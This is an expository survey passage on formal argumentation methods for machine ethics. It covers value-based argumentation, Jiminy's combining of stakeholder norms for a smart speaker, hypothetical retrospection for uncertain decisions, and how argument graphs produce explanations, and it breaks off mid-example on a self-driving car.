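Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before falling into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he enters and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he must compensate Carla.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
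|---|---|---|
| H1: Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives | life | H5 |
| H2: It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights | property | H1 |
| H3: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | property | H2, H6 |
| H4: Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay | life | H3 |
| H5: Poverty is no defence for theft | property | H4 |
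| H6: Hal is endangering Carla's life | life | H1 |
| H7: Carla has plenty of insulin | fact | H6 |

Coleman's version has only the first three arguments. Another legal scholar, George Christie, added H4 to argue that Hal owes no compensation. The rest come from Bench-Capon's extension of the debate. The accepted arguments at each stage are:

| Arguments in play | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
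|---|---|---|
| H1 to H3 | H1, H3 | H1, H3 |
| H1 to H4 | H1, H2, H4 | H1, H3, H4 |
| H1 to H6 | H2, H4, H5, H6 | H1, H3, H5 |
| H1 to H7 | H1, H2, H4, H7 | H1, H3, H5, H7 |

Before H4 is added, the two audiences agree that Hal was justified and should compensate Carla. Once it is added, they disagree about compensation. For the life-first audience, H4 defeats H3, which leaves H2 standing, but H2's attack on H1 fails because life outranks property. This audience concludes that Hal was justified and need not pay. For the property-first audience, H4's attack on H3 fails and H3 defeats H2, so Hal was justified and must pay. In a graph without values, H4 would defeat H3, H2 would survive and defeat H1, and nobody could accept that Hal was justified.

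H6 concerns Carla's life, so it defeats H1 for the life-first audience. This audience cannot use H3 in reply, since H4 has defeated H3 and a property argument could not defeat H6 anyway. Oddly, the people who care most about life can no longer accept that Hal was justified in saving his own life. The property-first audience still can, because for them compensation answers the danger to Carla.

H7 ends that disagreement. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, arguing that denying facts because of one's values is wishful thinking. H7 therefore defeats H6 for everyone, and both audiences accept H1 again, though they still disagree about compensation. H1 is now what Bench-Capon calls objectively acceptable, meaning that every audience accepts it, however they rank their values.

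The agreement depends on the fact being settled. If someone argues that Carla was running short, that argument and H7 attack each other with equal force. The life-first audience then has two preferred extensions, one with H1 and one without, and what looked like a clash of values is now a disagreement about whether Carla was running short. (Bench-Capon leaves H5 out of the second extension, although its only attacker, H1, is defeated there.)

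The outcome also depends on how the modeller divides the story into arguments. Bench-Capon had modelled the same case differently a year earlier, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002). There, the demand for compensation is part of the same argument that attacks the claim that Hal was justified. In one variant Carla is a pharmacist, so her own life is not at risk, and only the life-first audience accepts that Hal was justified. In the later graph, once Carla has plenty of insulin, both audiences accept that claim. Carla is out of danger in both versions and the two values are the same, so the results differ because of which claims Bench-Capon wrote as separate arguments.

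### How arguments get their values

Someone still has to attach the values to the arguments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this in *Value-based Argumentation* with a template for practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. The template has five slots: the current circumstances, an action, the new circumstances it would bring about, the goal these would achieve, and the value the goal promotes. The care robot might argue that she has missed her dose, so it should phone the nurse, so that the nurse knows, so that someone checks her blood pressure, which protects her health.

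The template comes with seventeen critical questions, and each can produce an attack. Are the circumstances as stated? Would the action have the stated consequences? Is there another way to achieve the goal, such as asking her again after breakfast? Does the action have a side effect that harms another value, such as her privacy? Might other people act differently from what the plan assumes? For example, the nurse may not come. Is the value legitimate at all? Bench-Capon's 2003 paper leaves this question aside by assuming that everyone accepts every value.

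Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an idea from the philosopher John Searle to explain why facts have a special rank. Beliefs have to fit the world, and there is only one, so a disagreement about the past or present has a right answer. When people act, they try to make the world fit their desires, and reasonable people can desire different futures.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because people's values also influence which premises they will argue from. Wallner and colleagues build this into ASPIC+. Each person gives a proposition a weight under each value and sets a minimum weight for each value. If any weight is below its minimum, the person will not argue from the proposition and asserts its negation instead. In their example, one person sets minimums of 2 and 1 for two values and gives a proposition weights of 3 and 2, so keeps it. The other sets minimums of 1 and 3 and gives it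 weights of 2 and 2, so rejects it because the second weight is too low.

A daughter who puts safety first may therefore insist that her mother gets confused in the mornings, while her mother, who prizes her independence, denies it. On the graph, this dispute about a fact is undermining. A doctor's assessment would settle a purely factual dispute, but it may not change either woman's mind here. Wallner and colleagues protect axioms from the filter, so a designer who wants to rule out wishful thinking can enter the assessment as an axiom, but must then decide which facts are beyond question.

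### Weak reasons that add up

Suppose the robot has one reason to phone the nurse tonight, to prevent harm, and three reasons not to: the woman asked it not to, the call would wake a nurse who has just come off a double shift, and the last call frightened her. Plausibly, none of the three outweighs the reason to call on its own, but together they do. Philosophers and logicians call this accrual of reasons.

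No ranking of values gives that verdict, because defeat compares one attacker with one target at a time. If none of the three reasons is enough alone, the audience must rank preventing harm above each of the three values involved. All three attacks then fail even when made together, and adding more of the same kind would not help.

The obvious repair is to add an argument for each combination of reasons and give it its own strength. Three reasons make 7 combinations, and ten make 1,023. A program cannot simply calculate a combination's strength by adding up the strengths of its reasons. Henry Prakken, one of the developers of ASPIC+, gives a counterexample in his 2005 study of accrual. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be pleasant, so the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone.

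Another repair is to rank whole situations. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, starts from a ranked list of cases, each of which describes a situation and what to do in it. An argument from premises to a conclusion holds, for now, if the conclusion is true in at least one of the top-ranked cases among those where the premises are true. His driving example has three cases, from most to least preferred:

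1. Keep driving.
2. There is a risk of collision. Stop abruptly.
3. There is a risk of collision and someone is close behind. Brake carefully.

Given only a risk of collision, cases 2 and 3 both fit. Case 2 ranks higher, so the conclusion is to stop abruptly. Given that someone is also close behind, only case 3 fits, and the conclusion is to brake carefully.

The same method can represent the three reasons against phoning the nurse. The designer ranks phoning above not phoning in situations where only one reason is present, and reverses the order where all three are. The drawback is that someone has to rank every combination, and the list quickly gets long. With two possible actions, three considerations that may each be present or absent produce 16 cases, and ten produce 2,048.

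In Liao and colleagues' graph, each attack already compares two actions on all seven duties. But reasons aren't combined into a total there either, because the clauses check each duty separately.

### How deep a conflict goes

Two arguments that attack each other form the same graph whether the question is when to serve tea or whether to resuscitate someone. Ranking the values behind the arguments helps only a little, because a ranking doesn't record how much of each value is at stake. For an audience that ranks life above property, the property argument against Hal fails whether he used one vial of Carla's insulin or burned down her house to keep warm.

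Atkinson and Bench-Capon meet this difficulty when they model the Ultimatum Game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. About half of the people who receive an offer below 30% turn it down, so the size of the offer matters. Their model gives the second player a threshold above which an offer is fair and below which it is an insult. One threshold is enough for this game, but the designer of a care robot would have to set one for each kind of harm or intrusion that comes in degrees. The alternative is to give arguments numerical strengths.

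Value-based argumentation keeps a record of what an audience has overridden. The life-first audience accepts both H1, that Hal was justified, and H2, that it is wrong to infringe property rights, even though H2's attack on H1 fails. This fits Ross's view that an outweighed promise still counts for something.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that overridden objections can help break ties. In their example, a government can reduce road deaths with speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or with driver education, which costs money. If saving lives outranks both concerns, they lean towards education because it doesn't require overriding a privacy objection. But it does require overriding the objection about cost, so choosing education still depends on a judgement that privacy matters more than money, which the tie-breaking rule doesn't provide.

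### Defending the ranking

In the same example, small changes to the ranking of values can change the policy. If the order is budget, life, freedom, and compliance with speed limits, the government installs cameras. If life and freedom swap places, it does nothing, because education costs too much and cameras intrude too much on freedom. Most of the moral judgement is in the ranking, but the graph, which has arguments about cameras, has none for putting life before freedom.

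Sanjay Modgil, the other main developer of ASPIC+, made it possible to argue formally about rankings by allowing arguments to attack attacks. "Life matters more than property" then becomes an argument that attacks H2's attack on H1. "Property matters more than life" is another argument, and the two attack each other. Modgil and Bench-Capon showed how to rewrite such a graph as an ordinary Dung graph by adding arguments for the claims that certain arguments hold and that certain defeats succeed. Dung's definitions then apply unchanged, although the graph is larger and harder to read.

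A further argument, which states the audience's order of values, settles the conflict between the two ranking arguments. If nothing attacks that argument, the ranking is still undefended, only one level up. If something does attack it, it will need a defence in turn. A patient can now give a reason why autonomy should come first in her own home, and the graph can include it, but how much that reason should count remains a moral question.

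Courts often defend a ranking by citing earlier decisions. Verheij models a series of New York cases about which state's or country's law should govern an injury. From 1938 to 1959, the courts in these cases applied the law of the place where the injury happened. They made an exception in 1961. In 1963, in *Babcock v Jackson*, the court chose the law of the place most closely connected with the dispute. Verheij reproduces the change by ranking the 1963 case above the others. His model shows what follows from the court's decision, but it takes the higher rank as an input and contains no reason for it. The ethicists' verdicts behind the eldercare robot's clauses are also inputs, with no reasons for them in the model.

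One can also avoid choosing a ranking by looking for arguments that every audience accepts, but this takes more computing time. Two values have 2 strict rankings, the eldercare robot's seven duties have 5,040, and twenty values have more than two billion billion. Checking an argument under a given ranking is fast, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether it survives under every ranking is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This hardly matters for a handful of duties. A greater limitation is that an argument for one duty over another may well fail to win over every audience, since an audience that ranks the other duty higher can usually reject it.

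### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's objection is more fundamental because it concerns the rules themselves. As a particularist, he thinks that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. He argues, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), that a fact which is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I learn that you stole it from the library, Dancy says, I have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one.

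The same can happen with the tablet. A missed dose is normally a reason to call the nurse. But suppose the woman's blood pressure is unusually low this morning. The tablet would have lowered it further, so the missed dose now counts, if anything, against calling. A rule that always treats a missed dose as a reason to call would be wrong about this case even if another rule outweighed it.

John Horty, a philosopher and logician, replies in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). He represents reasons with default logic, a formal system for defeasible reasoning in which some rules take priority over others and a rule can exclude another rule from consideration. In that style, three rules cover the tablet:

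- d1: missed dose ⇒ call the nurse
- d2: missed dose and low blood pressure ⇒ do not call about the dose
- d3: low blood pressure ⇒ d1 does not apply

If the robot knows only that she missed a dose, d1 is the only rule whose condition holds, and the robot calls. If it also knows that her blood pressure is low, d3 excludes d1, and d2 gives the opposite conclusion. The missed dose then stops being a reason to call, rather than being outweighed. The three general rules are the same in both cases, although the missed dose counts differently in each, so Dancy's observation doesn't imply that there are no moral principles. ASPIC+ can represent the example too, because d3 is an undercutting defeater.

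Dancy could answer that d2 misdescribes the reason by combining it with a condition. On his view, the missed dose is the reason against calling, and the low blood pressure is a condition that makes it one. The robot would do the same thing on either description, but it might give the woman a different explanation.

Dancy also points out that circumstances can weaken a reason without cancelling it. A dose that is forty minutes late is still some reason for concern. Undercutting cannot express this, because a rule either applies or does not. Horty can express it by letting some rules set the priorities of others, so that a short delay lowers the priority of d1. That requires more rules, and somebody has to justify the priorities they assign.

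Horty's reply shows that general rules can accommodate any exception somebody has written down, but not that anyone can write down enough exceptions. On this point, Dancy's doubt still applies to machines. The eldercare robot could not have used d3, because none of its ten perceptions concerns blood pressure.

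## How does a system decide when people or moral theories disagree?

A ranking of values can settle a conflict for one audience, but a home robot has to satisfy several. The woman who refuses her blood pressure tablet, her daughter, the clinic and the robot's manufacturer may all rank their values differently. The robot's designers may also disagree about which moral theory it should use. One group of researchers handles conflicts between people by combining their norms step by step, while another handles conflicts between theories by asking how someone could defend each action after seeing its results.

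### Norms from every stakeholder

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a program called Jiminy that advises a machine on behalf of its stakeholders, the people and institutions that the machine's behaviour affects. Nobody can consult the manufacturer and a regulator every time a smart speaker hears something worrying, so a knowledge engineer asks the stakeholders beforehand which situations they consider morally sensitive and what the machine should do in them. Jiminy stores each stakeholder's answers as duties, permissions and rules about what counts as what.

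The stakeholders don't have to share a moral theory, or even have one. Jiminy has four levels and can stop at the first one without a dilemma. It then recommends every duty that appears in at least one extension. Liao and colleagues use this approach because they don't want to decide by majority vote, or to put the law above the user or the manufacturer in every case.

### The smart speaker

The paper's main example is the smart speaker whose maker is registered in Norway. The speaker collects data about its users, and in that data it has found signs of a danger that could cost many lives. The law, the user and the manufacturer all have norms that apply. These norms produce six arguments:

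| Argument | Whose norms | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1: the manufacturer made the speaker | law | comply with the law | J2 |
| J2: the speaker collects user data | user | protect users' privacy | J1, J3, J5 |
| J3: the speaker has found a threat | user | report the threat | none |
| J4: the manufacturer is registered in Norway | manufacturer | it does business in Norway | none |
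| J5: the speaker has found a threat | manufacturer | collect data without permission | J1, J2, J6 |
| J6: the manufacturer does business in Norway (from J4) | manufacturer and law | comply with the GDPR | J5 |

Liao and colleagues stipulate which conclusions conflict, such as "comply with the law" and "protect users' privacy". Two of the attacks run only one way, from J2 to J3 and from J5 to J1.

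At the first level, Jiminy considers each stakeholder separately. The law's graph has the preferred extension {J1}, the user's has {J2}, and the manufacturer's has {J4, J5}. J6 needs norms from two stakeholders, so it doesn't exist yet. The user also has a norm in favour of reporting threats, but her privacy norm defeats it. The three stakeholders' duties all conflict with one another.

At the second level, the first five arguments go into one graph, which has two preferred extensions. Under {J3, J4, J5}, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat. Under {J2, J4}, it protects privacy. Neither extension contains J1, because J5 attacks J1 and only J2 could defend J1 against J5, but J2 also conflicts with J1. Liao and colleagues count the law's conflicts with the other two stakeholders as resolved at this level, but those conflicts disappear only because the law's argument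 is rejected.

At the third level, Jiminy pools the norms themselves, so that a single argument can draw on several stakeholders. This makes J6 possible, because the law's norm about the GDPR can now build on J4. There are now three preferred extensions:

- {J1, J3, J4, J6}: comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat
- {J3, J4, J5}: collect data without permission, and report the threat
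- {J2, J4, J6}: protect privacy, and comply with the GDPR

Liao and colleagues say that pooling the norms makes matters worse here because it adds a new conflict and resolves none of the old ones. But J6 also defends J1 against J5, so complying with the law becomes an option again. The third level has more extensions than the second because it no longer leaves out one party's position.

At the fourth level, Jiminy adds rules for ranking the stakeholders. If the speaker collects user data, the law ranks above the manufacturer. The law ranks above the user if the speaker has found a threat; otherwise, the user ranks above the law. Attacks on a higher-ranked argument now fail, and J5's one-way attack on J1 reverses direction. J6 gains priority over J5 because J6 rests partly on the law.

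Leaving aside the two arguments that state the ranking, nothing now attacks J1, J4 or J6, so F(∅) = {J1, J4, J6}. J1 defends J3 by attacking J2, so the only extension is {J1, J3, J4, J6}. The speaker complies with the law and the GDPR, reports the threat, and gives up its user's privacy.

The law has no norm about threats in this example. The duty to report comes from the user, and her privacy norm defeated it when Jiminy considered only her norms. Ranking the law above her therefore reversed the outcome of a conflict between two of her own norms. She could reasonably object that this conflict was hers to settle.

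### A permission in place of a ranking

In a variant of the example, the third level is enough. Liao and colleagues replace the law's GDPR norm with one that permits a company doing business in Norway not to protect its users' privacy. This norm and the manufacturer's registration together produce a permission argument that defeats both J2 and J5. J1 and J3 then have no surviving attackers, and under the only extension, the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

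The built-in priority of permissions over duties has settled the dilemma, even though nobody has ranked the stakeholders. The user loses her privacy because of a legal permission and a manufacturer's classification, neither of which she had any part in.

It is also doubtful that the permission should defeat J5. Being allowed to neglect users' privacy is hardly a reason against collecting their data without asking, and the list of conflicts in the paper's preprint doesn't include this one. Without that attack, J5 would survive and defeat J1, and the speaker would collect the data and report the threat.

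### Who ranks the stakeholders?

Liao and colleagues take the ranking rules as given and say that their source depends on the field of application. They avoid a single fixed order because people may not agree on one, and they compare the stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which ranks above the others. But whoever writes the ranking rules decides the disputes that the first three levels leave open, and they give no procedure for choosing that person. In the woman's home, the rule "if she has missed a dose, the clinic ranks above her" would settle most arguments about her medicine in advance.

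The losing party can at least see the ranking. Jiminy can explain to the speaker's user that J1 stands because her attack on it failed, since the law ranks above her when there is a threat.

Disputing the ranking is harder because only Jiminy's own norms can rank stakeholders. The user can't add an argument that her privacy should come first. Modgil's arguments about rankings would let her do this, but Liao and colleagues leave them out for simplicity. She could challenge a ranking rule's condition if it were a matter of classification, such as whether a danger counts as life-threatening. But the condition here is that the speaker has found a threat, and she can't challenge that because the system treats it as a fact all stakeholders share.

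Jiminy also interacts only with other parts of the machine, never directly with users. Liao and colleagues mention that users could have a switch to turn Jiminy off, but using it would lift every constraint Jiminy places on the machine, even if the user wanted to correct only one.

Openness may also discourage stakeholders from giving their reasons. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that Jiminy exposes each stakeholder's reasons to the others. A manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with its partners, so it may put as little as possible into its norms.

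### No dilemma is not the same as agreement

An argument can go unopposed because nobody thought of the objection. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that Jiminy can handle only situations the stakeholders predicted. If the woman's daughter never imagined a mix-up between two pills, her norms don't cover it, and Jiminy can't distinguish her lack of an objection from consent.

Jiminy can also report that it has no dilemma when it has no advice to give. Liao and colleagues allow designers to use the grounded extension instead of the preferred extensions. At the second level of the speaker example, J4 is the only argument without an attacker, and it attacks nothing, so the grounded extension is {J4}. This extension contains no duties, so none conflict. By the paper's definition, the dilemma is resolved, although Jiminy recommends nothing.

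The rule for combining extensions can also produce a recommendation that no one's view supports. Suppose the daughter says that her mother's slide from the chair counts as a fall, so the robot should call the nurse. The mother says it doesn't count as one, so the robot should help her up. The two classifications conflict and produce two extensions, but the two duties are compatible, so Jiminy would recommend both calling the nurse and helping the mother up. This may be a sensible compromise, but the women still disagree about what happened.

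### How fast the search grows

Each new argument doubles the number of sets that might be extensions. If we leave out arguments that only state facts, the three separate graphs at the first level have 2, 4 and 4 such sets. The combined graph has 32, adding J6 raises this to 64, and adding the two ranking arguments raises it to 256. A graph of thirty arguments has more than a billion. Programs don't have to check every set, and they can compute the grounded extension quickly even for large graphs.

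For urgent decisions, such as a self-driving car's, Liao and colleagues suggest that the system work up through the levels and use the best recommendation it has when time runs out. With preferred extensions, the smart speaker would have no recommendation until it finished the fourth level.

### Defending a choice after the fact

Jiminy's norms specify what to do in a situation, but not how to deal with uncertain outcomes. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) address this with a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision maker imagines each way an action could turn out and asks whether the choice would still be defensible in hindsight.

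In Hansson's example, you can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Tossing the coin is the choice you could defend however it turned out. Even if you lost, you could say that an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple, whereas if you took the apple, you would have to admit that you passed up that chance.

Kolker and colleagues turn this into an argument graph. Every possible outcome of every action produces an argument that it was acceptable to choose that action, given that it led to this outcome with this probability. For each moral theory, an argument for one action attacks an argument for another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

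1. Did the second outcome violate the theory in a way that the first did not?
2. Was the second action more likely than the first to violate it?

For a consequentialist theory, the questions become whether the first outcome had greater utility and whether the first action had greater expected utility. People can use the second question to defend a reasonable gamble that went badly.

The system chooses an action if nothing attacks any of its arguments. If there is no such action, it adds up the probabilities of each action's unattacked outcomes and chooses the action with the highest total, which the paper calls the action's acceptability. The system does not use Dung's extensions, so an attacked argument counts as attacked even if its attacker is also attacked.

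### The library

The paper's test case is a university's automated library. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system detects that every other student on the course has borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which means using the other students' data without their consent, or it can ignore this pattern.

If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it, so the overall chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out. If the system ignores the book, the chance of passing is 0.30 and there is nothing to find out. Kolker and colleagues try five sets of moral considerations:

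| What matters | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |
| discovery is immeasurably worse than failing | 5% risk of discovery | no risk | ignore |
| passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | 0.54, breaks the rule | 0.30, keeps the rule | ignore |

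In the first case, the only argument attacked is the one in which the system ignores the book and the student fails. Four arguments attack it, one for each outcome in which the system recommends the book and the student passes. The student may also fail after a recommendation, but that outcome is defensible because recommending the book gave the better chance of passing.

The third choice depends on a very small difference in how bad discovery is judged to be. Recommending the book wins as long as discovery is less than 4.8 times as bad as passing is good, and the example gives a designer no basis for choosing between 4 and 5. Kolker and colleagues admit that such values are subjective. As an alternative, they sort utilities into classes, where any amount in a higher class outweighs everything below it. The fourth row works this way, but it means that even a one-in-a-million risk of discovery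 would outweigh the student's chance of passing. They acknowledge this difficulty, noting that it is harder to justify giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

With a single scale of utility, the procedure always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An argument can attack another only if its action has the higher expected utility, so nothing attacks the best action. Every worse action has at least one outcome with lower utility than some outcome of the best action, so an argument for the best action always attacks it. Kolker and colleagues present their method as an improvement on maximizing expected utility, but it gives the same answer in the first three rows. Any improvement has to come from the classes of utility or from combining theories.

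### Adding a rule

In the last row, Kolker and colleagues add a deontological theory, under which some acts are wrong whatever their results. Its rule against misusing people's data could come from British data protection law or from the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad means to a good end.

On its own, this rule favours ignoring the book, because all eight outcomes of recommending it involve a violation and neither outcome of ignoring it does. When the system combines the rule with the value of passing, both actions come under attack. Recommending the book has an acceptability of 0. Ignoring it has an acceptability of 0.3, because the attacked outcome, in which the student fails, has a probability of 0.7. The system therefore ignores the book.

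The paper calls this a moral dilemma, but its pseudocode would not detect it. When two theories produce attacks in opposite directions between the same two arguments, the pseudocode records neither attack. Ignoring the book would then have an acceptability of 1, as if nobody objected to leaving the student to fail.

The rule prevails here partly because recommending the book is certain to break it. If the rule instead forbade letting the other students find out, recommending the book would break it with a probability of only 0.05. Recommending would then have an acceptability of 0.95, against 0.3 for ignoring, so the system would recommend the book. The force of a supposedly absolute prohibition therefore depends on how likely an action is to break it.

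### When the dilemma survives

Jiminy's ranking rules don't always produce a single answer. They may not cover the two parties in dispute, and they can't directly settle a conflict between two norms of the same stakeholder. Liao and colleagues suggest presenting each extension's recommendation as a possibility, with an explanation. That works if someone is there to choose, but they don't say what the machine should do in the meantime.

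Hypothetical retrospection nearly always produces a choice, because one action usually has a higher score than the others. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method from single actions to plans. They also let stakeholders rank the moral theories, or rank them equally if unsure. An attack based on one theory fails if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan under attack. For each plan, the system multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the number of attacks on that outcome. It adds up the results to get the plan's "non-acceptability" and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

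They test this on the two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal's next delivery of insulin is 200 minutes away, and without insulin he has a 60% chance of dying in every ten-minute step. If he takes Carla's, she has a 10% chance of dying in each step. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's:

| Theories | Hal's plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally | take the insulin | 0.109 |
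| Hal's welfare ranks first | take the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranks first | stay at home | 0 |
| equal ranks, plus a rule against stealing | take the insulin | 0.237 |

With equal ranks, some objections remain because Hal may take the insulin and die anyway. Ranking either person first brings the score to zero, although the two rankings lead to opposite plans. When Carla comes first, Hal is almost certain to die, but the score is still zero. A low score therefore means that the chosen theories and their ranking leave little to object to, and someone may still have been wronged. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the stakeholders who must approve the system, and these may include the people it affects.

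The plans in this test were small, with 286 combinations of situation and time, and each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The number of ways a plan can unfold may grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues expect running time and memory use to do the same. They recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Later versions and tests

The original papers on Jiminy and hypothetical retrospection both use worked examples, which show what the methods recommend for a given set of norms or theories, but not whether the people involved would accept the results. The related *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) also uses a worked example, applying numerical weights to a patient's dilemma. The University of Luxembourg lists a successor to Jiminy called Dialogue Jiminy, and Pardo and colleagues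 discuss creating a platform for user studies.

Alcaraz has tested a system that builds on Jiminy, but only in simulation. The system trains a machine by trial and error, and after each action it uses the stakeholders' arguments to decide whether the machine has broken a norm. It therefore doesn't need to work out in advance which actions are legitimate, a task Alcaraz considers unrealistic in a complicated and uncertain environment.

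The tests involved a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with a taxi company and the law as stakeholders. One norm forbade stopping on the road. The company's argument that taxis need to pick up passengers defeated this norm, unless the law could counter that there was a parking space nearby. In the basic version of the task, the taxi quickly learned to avoid violations while earning close to the highest possible reward.

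If the arguments about a norm are deadlocked, Alcaraz's system applies a fixed order of stakeholders. If this doesn't break the deadlock, the norm lapses and the machine is treated as having done nothing wrong. This is a poor default for a norm that protects someone, because an opponent can defeat the norm by forcing such a deadlock, though it may be acceptable for a parking rule.

Alcaraz also proposes removing the stakeholders' norms from the machine after training, to keep their reasons private. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident, with something like a search warrant. This would address the manufacturer's worry about secrecy, but a passenger who thought the taxi had treated her unfairly could no longer see whose argument had prevailed.

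## What explanations does an argument graph give, and do people find them natural?

If the machine still stores the arguments, a passenger can find out whose argument prevailed. The explanation starts with the argument for the action, then gives the arguments that attack it and the accepted arguments that defeat those attackers. In the blood pressure tablet example, the doctor's order supports offering the tablet, the woman's refusal attacks that argument, and the argument that she mixed up her tablets defeats the refusal. The robot can therefore tell her that it is still offering the tablet because she was refusing a different one.

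Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, turn this procedure into a definition. Argument A directly defends argument B if A attacks an attacker of B, and indirectly defends B if A defends a defender of B. The explanation of an accepted argument consists of the accepted arguments that defend it directly or indirectly.

The definition gives some odd explanations. No argument attacks the eldercare robot's argument for warning the patient, so none defends it, and its explanation is empty. In the dispute over calling the nurse, the two arguments attack each other, so each defends itself. If the robot accepts the argument that it should notify nobody, one formally correct explanation is that same argument.

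### How much can an explanation leave out?

In a large graph, dozens of arguments may defend the one in question, and few people want to hear them all. The computer scientists Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni proposed keeping only the related arguments and looking for the smallest set of them. Borg and Bex added tests of whether those arguments are sufficient or necessary. Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026), in *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, illustrate the definitions with a crime. The letters are theirs:

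| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A: Jessie saw Stephen at the crime scene at the time of the crime, so he is guilty | none |
| B: Stephen's father testifies that Stephen was at dinner with his family | A |
| C: Stephen testifies that he has never been to the crime scene | A |
| E: Stephen's father can be very forgetful | B |
| F: Neither Stephen nor his father is a reliable witness to what Stephen did | B, C |
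| G: A photograph shows Stephen at the scene two years ago | C |
| I: Someone used Jessie's credit card near the scene around that time | none |

(The paper counts eight arguments but lists these seven.)

An explanation of A is sufficient if its arguments defend A, do not attack one another, and together defeat every attacker of A and of themselves. It is compact if no part of it is sufficient alone. It is minimal if no sufficient explanation has fewer arguments.

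There are 15 ways to choose one or more arguments from E, F, G and I. Eight of them include I, which defends nothing, so they fail. {E} fails because it leaves C standing, and {G} fails because it leaves B standing. The sufficient explanations are the other five: {F}, {E, F}, {F, G}, {E, G} and {E, F, G}. Only {F} and {E, G} are compact, since the other three contain F and don't need anything else. {F} is the minimal explanation. (The paper prints {G} at one point, apparently a slip.)

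The definition leaves out argument I, but this is not obviously right. The credit card places Jessie near the scene, which makes it more believable that Jessie saw Stephen there. A graph that records only attacks cannot represent this support, so argument I is treated as irrelevant.

An argument is necessary for A if no admissible set contains A without it. Here no argument is necessary, because {A, F} and {A, E, G} are both admissible. E and G would still defend A if Stephen's lawyer found an unanswerable objection to F. A minimal explanation therefore gives a sufficient reason for the conclusion, but removing that reason may not overturn the conclusion. Someone contesting a decision could waste her effort attacking the one argument she was shown.

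### Why this and not that?

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. An answer explains both why the argument for the chosen action is acceptable and why the argument for the rival action is not. To explain the rejection, Borg and Bex collect the rejected argument's direct and indirect attackers that the extension does not defeat. One of these attackers is necessary for the rejection if deleting it from the graph would make the rejected argument acceptable.

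In the tablet case, a single argument, the mix-up, both defends the argument for offering the tablet and defeats the argument for dropping the matter. Without it, the robot would drop the matter. In Stephen's case, by contrast, neither E nor F is necessary for rejecting his father's testimony, because each is sufficient on its own.

A graph contains answers to such questions only for options that somebody has represented in it. If the woman asks why the robot didn't come back after breakfast, and the graph has no argument for coming back then, it contains no reason for rejecting that option.

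The robot can also present the same material in a conversation, one objection at a time. It states its argument, the person objects, and the robot must reply with an argument that attacks the objection. In one standard version of this dialogue game, the robot may not repeat itself within a line of argument, and an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the robot has a reply to every possible objection. When the woman mentions her refusal, the robot mentions the sleeping pill, and she has nothing to add. If the robot argues for notifying nobody by citing her right to decide, someone can object that a missed dose could harm her. The robot could only repeat its argument, which the rules forbid, so it loses, consistent with the empty grounded extension in that case. If it knows that one missed dose does no harm, it can say so and win.

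The person hears only about the objections she raises, which keeps the explanation short. But she has to think of them first.

### Norms, principles and priorities

An explanation that lists an argument's defenders can miss the main reason when a ranking of values settles the conflict. If autonomy ranks above preventing harm, for example, no attack on the argument for leaving the nurse alone succeeds. The argument then has no defenders to list, so the explanation is empty and omits the ranking that decided the outcome.

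*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) presents LeSAC, a system built on ASPIC+ and meant to help designers of self-driving cars justify their decisions. LeSAC explains a conclusion by listing the norms in the argument for it and the legal or ethical principle behind the last of those norms. It also lists the norms and principle for an argument that defends the first one, and shows how the principles are ranked by priority.

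In one of their cases, a car with a passenger meets a dog on the road. Braking hard could endanger the passenger. The car can instead swerve into a street lamp or into a tree, and the system concludes that it should hit the tree. The explanation runs roughly as follows:

- The passenger is a citizen, so the car must keep him safe, so it must not brake hard. The principle is that citizens' lives have the highest priority.
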